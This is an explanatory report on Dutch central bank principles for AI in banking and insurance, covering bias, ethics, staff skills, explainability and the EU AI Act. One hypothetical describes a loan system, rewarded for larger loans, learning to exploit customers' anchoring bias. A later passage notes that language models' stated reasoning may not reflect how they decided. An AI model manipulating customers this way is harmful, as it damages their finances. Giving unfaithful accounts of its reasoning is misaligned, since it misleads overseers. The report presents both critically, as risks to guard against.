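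### Looking for bias in practice

Under principle 10, human review of AI systems that could affect customers substantially should also check for unintended bias, and customers can request a review on the same ground. Customers are unlikely to discover a pattern this way, because someone in group B who is refused sees only one decision, as does the officer who reads the file. The difference between 5% and 15.3% appears only when somebody adds up the results for each group.

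Even the totals can mislead, because the bank never learns which of the refused applicants would have repaid. It knows that it refused 9.3% of group A and 23.5% of group B. It also knows that, of the loans it granted under the original threshold, 12 of 544 in group A fail (2.2%), compared with 18 of 306 in group B (5.9%). A manager with only these figures might conclude that the bank had been too lenient with group B, even though it refused 52 applicants in that group who would have repaid.

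*Artificial intelligence in the insurance sector*, a joint study by DNB and the AFM from July 2019, is more specific about testing. The AFM expected insurers to use the study's ten considerations as a starting point. To look for discrimination, an insurer can run the model on identical test groups that differ only in a suspect variable or proxy, or on invented customers. It can also check false positives separately from the overall results, and this check would expose the problem in the loan model. Tests with invented customers are easy to run, but they find only the proxies that someone thought to vary.

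If the insurer cannot rule out unlawful discrimination, DNB and the AFM want it to consider not using the model for pricing, accepting customers or detecting fraud. An insurer that still wants to use a discriminatory proxy must show that the distinction serves an objective aim and is proportionate to it. The model's purpose also matters. According to the AFM study, a distinction between men and women is less problematic when an insurer estimates how much it must set aside for future claims than when it sets a customer's premium.

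The NVB supported human involvement but proposed a lower standard, that AI "should not increase unintentional bias". A model that copied the prejudices of the loan officers it replaced would meet that standard but fall short of principle 10, under which the institution tries to detect and minimise bias from any source.

### An ethical code and limits set beforehand

The two principles on ethics go beyond the law. As AI takes over tasks that used to require human intelligence, van der Burgt wants customers to be able to trust that it will not mistreat or harm them.

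Under Principle 11, institutions should set out objectives, standards and requirements in an ethical code. An institution's policy should include criteria for which processes are suitable for AI and which models, methods and data are allowed. For example, an insurer could decide to let AI sort disability claims but not reject them, and never to use social media data. Staff also need a way to raise ethical concerns with an ethics committee or another suitable body.

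Under principle 12, the institution decides what counts as an acceptable outcome before it sees the results, drawing on the law and its own values. If the bank in the example had decided that the false positive rates of any two groups may differ by at most five percentage points, the original model would have failed, with a gap of 10.3 points. If the bank had seen the profits before setting a limit, it might have found reasons to accept the gap.

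Principle 12 also covers manipulation. When an institution designs or approves AI that deals with customers, it must consider their interests, and the AI must not exploit their behaviour or psychological biases in ways that harm their financial well-being. Van der Burgt includes inadvertent exploitation, which can happen with systems that learn. Suppose a lender trains a system to choose the loan amount that customers see first, and rewards it for larger loans. Because people tend to stay close to the first figure they see, the system may learn to show €8,000 to customers who came for €5,000, although nobody at the lender planned this. Even if each loan is affordable and lawful, the lender should change the system.

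The insurance study deals with a related practice, behavioural pricing, in which an insurer bases part of the premium on how likely a customer is to buy or cancel a policy. This likelihood has little to do with the risk of a claim, so a driver who never compares prices may pay more than a driver with the same risk who does. In 2019 insurers were already using new data for this, such as clicks on their websites, but had not yet begun to set prices by very specific individual characteristics.

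DNB and the AFM want insurers that use AI in this way to consider how much effort they can expect from an average, rational customer, how much harm a bad choice would do, and how hard it would be to protect people from it. The AFM study notes that what an insurer can expect of young or university-educated people may be unreasonable to expect of the elderly, and that a poor choice of car insurance probably does less damage than a poor choice of disability insurance. If AI makes it much easier to protect customers, an insurer that does not use it may fail in its duty of care.

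Under principle 12, the institution must avoid harmful exploitation. In the study, DNB and the AFM go further and want AI to encourage decisions that benefit the customer. In the loan example, a lender could meet the first standard by showing the €5,000 the customer asked for, but to meet the second it might have to point out that €4,000 would be enough.

### Does AI need its own ethical code?

The NVB opposed a separate code for AI. It argued that ethics applies to everything a bank does and that the standards should not depend on the technology. Banks already had the Bankers' Oath, a duty of care and, in some cases, ethics committees or ethics officers. The association also regarded ethics as varying between cultures, so it preferred abstract principles that leave banks free to decide how to apply them. It wanted DNB to drop the term "financial well-being", which has no legal definition,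 unless DNB meant the duty of care.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Principle 11 mentions an ethical code but does not rule out adding a chapter on AI to a bank's existing code, and van der Burgt accepts any suitable body for hearing concerns. Later practice largely matched what the banks wanted. DNB and AFM found that most institutions had not set up special AI ethics committees and took such matters to their existing ones.

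The argument from existing codes is incomplete, however, because an oath relies on the conscience of the person who takes it. A loan officer who has promised to put customers first may hesitate to sell an €8,000 loan to someone who needs €5,000, but the automatic system in the example optimises for whatever target its developers gave it. Someone has to turn the general promise into limits on data, targets and outcomes, because abstract principles in any document do not set those limits by themselves.

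The banks' complaint about the legal certainty of "financial well-being" is reasonable if DNB ever wants to enforce the principle. DNB and AFM still used the term again in 2024, in a passage on the duty of care and other rules that protect customers, so in practice financial well-being and the duty of care have moved closer together.

### Social acceptance and solidarity

An accurate model that does not unlawfully discriminate can still produce results that people consider unfair. The AFM study calls for "social explainability", meaning that an insurer can justify a result to society as well as explain it technically. People accept a risk factor more easily when they can see why it would cause more claims. They object more when an insurer excludes them because of a single characteristic, such as their occupation, and gives them no chance to show that they differ from the rest of the group.

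More detailed data can help here. The study mentions taxi drivers, who faced higher premiums or narrower cover as a group. With data on how each person drives, an insurer could offer careful drivers better terms, and others could lower their premiums by driving more safely. AI may also let insurers cover people they previously turned away for lack of information.

The same precision can weaken solidarity, the sharing of costs between people with different risks. DNB and the AFM were most concerned about products such as disability and life insurance, where finer risk assessment could mean higher premiums or exclusion for people with little influence over their risk. Someone with a hereditary illness, for example, can do less to lower their risk than a driver who can brake more gently. DNB and the AFM wanted insurers to lead the debate, but left it to society as a whole to decide how much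 solidarity it wants. This seems right, because an insurer that charged everyone the same premium while its competitors did not would lose its low-risk customers to them.

### No agreed definition, but a duty to assess

Five years after the SAFEST paper, DNB and AFM reported that society still had no consensus on what "fair AI" means. Institutions usually wrote their own policies, based on different interpretations of fairness, and several sectors asked for shared definitions. Insurers already had a common Ethical Framework from their trade association, which requires additional checks when they use AI. Without a similar framework for lending, two banks can use the same model on the same applicants and disagree about whether it is fair.

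The AI Act will make part of the work compulsory, though it will not settle the definition. Article 27 requires institutions to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system for either of the two high-risk financial uses, in credit and in life and health insurance (2024 wording, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*). The law firm Freshfields compares this timing to that of the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. An institution that has already done a data protection impact assessment can build on it.

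The institution describes the process in which it will use the system, how long it will use it and how often. It identifies the people and groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harm they might suffer. It also describes the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how customers can complain. It sends the results to the supervisory authority on a standard form and updates the assessment when circumstances change. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers the whole part of the Act that contains this duty.

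Article 27 is narrower than DNB's principles in some ways. Its list of financial uses omits car insurance pricing and the monitoring of transactions for money laundering, which is one of van der Burgt's examples. For the loan model, the bank would have to consider whether group B is likely to suffer and report the risk of wrongful refusals to the authority. The article sets no maximum for those refusals, so the bank would still have to decide whether 15.3% is acceptable.

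## Skills and transparency: who must understand the system, and how well

The limits, reviews and fall-back plans in the first twelve principles only work if the people in charge of them understand the AI. Van der Burgt compares AI with other tools that can cause accidents when used wrongly, and says the institution must make sure its people know enough to avoid them. Principles 13 to 15 set out who needs to know what.

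### Directors, risk staff and users

Under principle 13, which covers senior management, directors need enough up-to-date knowledge or experience to understand the risks of AI in the core business. For the loan model in the earlier examples, the board should know that the model turns away good customers, that the bank cannot count those mistakes from its own loan book, and that a recession can make the results worse. The board would not have to know how the model calculates a score. The managers responsible for AI applications need training in problems specific to AI.

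Under Principle 14, the risk and compliance staff who assess AI systems need enough expertise to do so properly. This is probably the most demanding of the three standards. In the recession example, a risk manager who did not know what the precision metric measures would have had no reason to object when it rose.

Under principle 15, everyone who works with an AI application should learn to use it responsibly and know its strengths and limits. A loan officer should know, for instance, that the model has no information about a new employment contract. Van der Burgt also wants training programmes to raise awareness of AI throughout the institution, but does not prescribe hours, tests or qualifications.

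The NVB replied that existing risk management rules required such knowledge, and that many institutions had already set up training. It thought the paper emphasised the board too much and preferred broad training for all senior managers. The difference is small, since principle 13 also covers managers, and its wording seems to let directors pool their knowledge. More usefully, the NVB suggested training AI developers in ethical decisions, because discriminatory effects are best prevented early in development. The skills principles do not mention developers separately.

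The banks also said that supervisors and policymakers needed the same skills, and listed policymakers' insufficient knowledge among the five main challenges for AI in banking. This was a fair point, because a bank can hardly get approval for a model that nobody at the supervisor can assess. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also wrote that authorities must train their staff to judge the explanations firms submit (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025, *Managing explanations*). They expect this to be hard, since even relatively simple models can be difficult to understand.

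Article 4 of the AI Act also deals with skills, but the EU weakened it in 2026. It originally required institutions to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the amending regulation, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the stricter duty did not suit every firm and was especially burdensome for smaller ones. A bank could now comply with article 4 by offering a suitable course, even if some of its risk managers learned little from it. The bank would still fall short of principle 14, which sets a standard for what those managers can do.

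### Openness inside the institution

Principle 16 concerns internal transparency. The institution explains its AI policy to all its staff, and documents and justifies important decisions about AI applications, their models and their data. It also records the limits of each model and data set, and when staff should stop using them.

The institution must keep its reasons for choosing a model available for review. If it puts accuracy above traceability and explainability, someone at the appropriate level has to approve the decision. In the earlier example, a simple model has a recall of 70% and an opaque one has 72%. At €5,000 per default, the opaque model saves €10,000 per 1,000 applicants, provided it does not flag more good payers. To choose it, someone must decide and record in writing that €10,000 is worth the loss of insight. Van der Burgt does not say how senior that person should be.

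The NVB assumed that the transparency principles also applied to customers and other outsiders. It wanted institutions to be open about their use of AI beforehand and able to explain results afterwards, within the limits of what they can disclose. This goes further than principle 16. Van der Burgt justifies transparency on the grounds that risk management, internal audit and supervision need it. Customers benefit mainly through the reviews they can request.

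### Explaining a credit score

Under principle 17, the institution should, where reasonable, be able to reproduce what a system did so that a reviewer can check it. It should also be able to show how the inputs affect the results, through a global explanation, a local explanation or both. A global explanation describes how inputs contribute to the model's results overall, while a local explanation describes how one result would change if the inputs changed.

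A simple invented credit score shows the difference. Every applicant starts with 50 points and needs 60 to get a loan.

| Input | Points | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Monthly income | +10 per €1,000 | €3,000: +30 | €2,500: +25 | −5 |
| Share of income spent on debts | −1 per percentage point | 12%: −12 | 15%: −15 | −3 |
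| Missed payments in the past year | −8 each | 0.5: −4 | 1: −8 | −4 |
| Score | | 64 | 52 | −12 |

For a global explanation, the bank looks at how much each input varies among all its applicants. Suppose incomes typically differ from the average by €1,000, debt shares by 8 percentage points and missed payments by 0.5. Income then typically moves a score by 10 points, debt shares by 8 and missed payments by 4, so income matters most overall and missed payments matter least.

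The local explanation for the refused applicant is that, without the one missed payment, the score would have been exactly 60 and the bank would have granted the loan. The applicant could also have reached 60 by cutting debt payments from €375 to €175 a month (7% of income).

Local explanations can mislead if they change one input and ignore its effect on the others. If the debt share stays at 15%, the applicant needs an income of €3,300 to reach 60 points. But if the debt payments stay at €375, a higher income also reduces the debt share, and about €3,040 is enough. The first figure is correct under the formula, but it is poor advice because it overstates the income the applicant needs.

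Anyone can check this score by hand. In a neural network, a missed payment has no fixed number of points, because its effect depends on all the other inputs, so developers use separate tools to explain the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe three of them. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, and for this simple score it would give roughly the last column of the table. LIME slightly alters one applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as one fewer missed payment.

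These tools do not make an opaque model transparent. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, an explanation may not match what the model did, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. A wrong explanation may still look plausible, which is dangerous when a loan officer relies on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that institutions may need several methods, partly because different audiences need different explanations.

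Van der Burgt expected some models to remain obscure, such as advanced convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images. In these cases, domain experts periodically evaluate the results to improve the institution's understanding of the model. For example, credit officers could read 100 decisions, mark the ones that make no sense to them, and discover that the model treats seasonal workers strangely. But they could also approve 100 sensible decisions that the model reached for bad reasons, so their review is a weaker check than a reliable explanation.

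### How much explanation is enough?

The NVB asked supervisors to accept less transparency than regression offers. It argued that complex models give up some explainability for accuracy and performance, and that they cannot be explained in simple terms because they describe a complex reality. It wanted the required explanation to depend on the audience and the impact of the results, and did not want the use of AI to raise the requirements by default.

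Some models do involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but a bank should not assume that its own will. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report by the Canadian supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which argues that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. A bank can test this on its own data, and if a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, the bank can use it without losing accuracy.

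The banks also pointed out that full transparency is sometimes undesirable, as in fraud detection. If a bank told customers that it checks transfers above €9,000, criminals would send €8,900. This is a good reason to keep some details from customers, but not from auditors or the supervisor, who have no motive to evade the check.

Van der Burgt returned to the subject in *Explainable AI in banking* (2020), an article in the *Journal of Digital Banking*. Van der Burgt observes that people easily agree that explainability is important but find it harder to agree on what it means, and that how much performance to give up for it is a separate question. Regulators and firms have to assess what kind and level of explanation each situation warrants. Van der Burgt concludes that trust is crucial, that supervisors and society need time to become comfortable with complex AI, and that the regulatory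 framework may have to change.

### What supervisors wanted and what banks expected

In 2021 van der Burgt and three researchers at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht examined how far banks and supervisors agreed. Their paper, *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), reports on 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisors. The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk models and money laundering detection. The version for the sector, De Nederlandsche Bank's *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector*, identifies the supervisors as DNB and the AFM.

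The researchers drew up ten types of information that could form part of an explanation. Some concern the model, such as its inputs, training data and accuracy, and the reasons for a result. Others concern the organisation around it, such as the design process, how feedback is handled, the training of the people who give explanations, and who is accountable. Supervisors said which types they considered relevant to their work, and banks said which they thought supervisors needed.

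| Use | Types relevant according to supervisors | Types relevant according to banks |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 10 | 6 and 10 |
| Credit risk | 10 | 6 (one bank) |
| Money laundering | 10 | 4, and 9 plus one in part |

Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors take a broader view of explainability than banks. The counts also show that the banks disagreed among themselves. Two of the five gave almost or exactly the same answer as the supervisors, while the other three left out the reasons for a particular result, which most people would consider the core of an explanation. The only types that every bank chose were the design rules and the development process.

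The participating banks said that demanding all ten types could amount to "micromanagement". It was also unclear whether some of the types were about explainability or were just information that a supervisor might request about any system. Kuiper and colleagues propose separating the explainability of a model from that of the system around it. One might ask why the model lowers the score by 8 points for a missed payment, whereas questions about the system include who checks the payment data and who decides when the bank stops using the score. The distinction is useful because a bank can fully answer questions about the system even if its model is a neural network. DNB's principles already contain both kinds of explainability, with most of principle 16 about the system and most of principle 17 about the model.

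The study is small, covering a few large banks in one country, and the researchers call it preliminary. Only one bank filled in the list for credit risk. The bank employees may also have known less about the law than the supervisors did. A supervisor loses nothing by calling every type relevant, so the ten out of ten may overstate what DNB and the AFM would request. Van der Burgt worked for one of the parties to the disagreement, but the Utrecht researchers conducted all the interviews and let the participants check the reports.

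### Why some models stayed simple

The interviews also showed why banks used complex AI for some purposes and not others. One bank used logistic regression with 10 to 15 variables to calculate the capital it needed for its mortgages. This standard technique adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. More advanced AI might have predicted better, but the bank expected approval to take too long. EU capital rules require models to be traceable and replicable, and a bank must run a new model alongside the old one for at least three years before approval. The first bank to introduce a new method had to allow at least another year and a half.

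DNB let banks use any type of model to detect money laundering, as long as they could explain it internally and to DNB. One bank combined fixed rules with several machine learning models, including one that reduced false alarms, one that scored customers by suspicion and one that looked for unusual patterns. The bank reported fewer false positives and false negatives than before. About 350 trained analysts there investigated the results and saw which features had made a case suspicious. A result is easier to explain to these specialists, who can consult other sources, than to a refused borrower, who may have only a letter.

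Banks asked whether having a human in the loop could reduce the need for explainability. The money-laundering case suggests that human review changes who needs the explanation. An analyst who sees only the label "suspicious" has to investigate the case from scratch, and may end up trusting every alert or ignoring them all.

In consumer credit, Dutch lending standards limit how much people can borrow given their financial situation, and these fixed rules explain most refusals. One bank used a model with ten variables to mark mortgages with traffic-light colours. The bank did not show staff exactly how the model worked, because they might have adjusted applications to get a green light. Withholding these details is compatible with principle 15 if staff still know what the model does badly.

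Kuiper and colleagues suspect that banks do not develop complex models because they do not know what supervisors will accept, while supervisors wait to see a real model before deciding. This uncertainty persisted in 2024, so the study's proposal for more contact between banks and supervisors during development seems sensible.

### Large language models

Large language models make principle 17 much harder to apply. They have billions of parameters, and their input is free text instead of a few variables. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, such a model produces its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations. The same question can therefore get different answers, which is awkward for an institution that has to reproduce a decision. A bank usually buys the model from a supplier and does not know what data the supplier used to train it.

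A language model's explanation of its own answer may be untrue. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Anthropic's researchers have partly traced the internal steps of one of their models, but this is still far from a full explanation.

A bank can run a simpler test. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and gives a missed payment as the reason. The bank submits the application 100 times with the missed payment and 100 times without it. If the model recommends refusal 80 times in the first set and 78 times in the second, the missed payment had little influence, even though the model gave it as the reason. The test gives a kind of local explanation, but only for one reason and one applicant.

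Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think language models' lack of explainability may limit them to low-risk work. More generally, they propose that supervisors consider allowing a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. A bank using such a model would need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic stop in extreme situations. The supervisor would set these conditions, whereas under principle 16 the bank itself approves the trade-off between explainability and performance.

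For capital calculations, they suggest allowing such models only for certain risks, or with a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. If the standard method gives €100 million and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least €80 million, even if its model calculates €60 million. This protects the bank against some of the model's hidden errors, but it doesn't help customers whom the model wrongly refuses.

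Supervisors are also working on better tools to explain the models that banks use. In Project Noor, the BIS, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority are building prototypes of such tools, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

### What the refused applicant can ask

Two articles of the AI Act deal with explanations more directly than article 4. Article 13, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the institutions using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement helps a bank that buys a credit model, but gives the bank's customers no right to an explanation.

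The European Commission's *Article 86*, which summarises the law as amended in July 2026, describes a right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions that significantly affect a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, the institution must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the listed high-risk systems, including both financial uses.

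The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it is therefore irrelevant where the GDPR gives one, as it does for fully automated decisions. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation for consumer loans. Article 86 will probably matter most for mortgages and for life and health insurance, when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a model.

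If the applicant with 52 points had applied for a mortgage, the bank would have to explain that it used a credit score and that the main elements were income, debts and a missed payment. It is less clear whether the bank would also have to say that the applicant would have passed without the missed payment. That local explanation is the most useful to the applicant, and the bank could easily provide it because the score is so simple.
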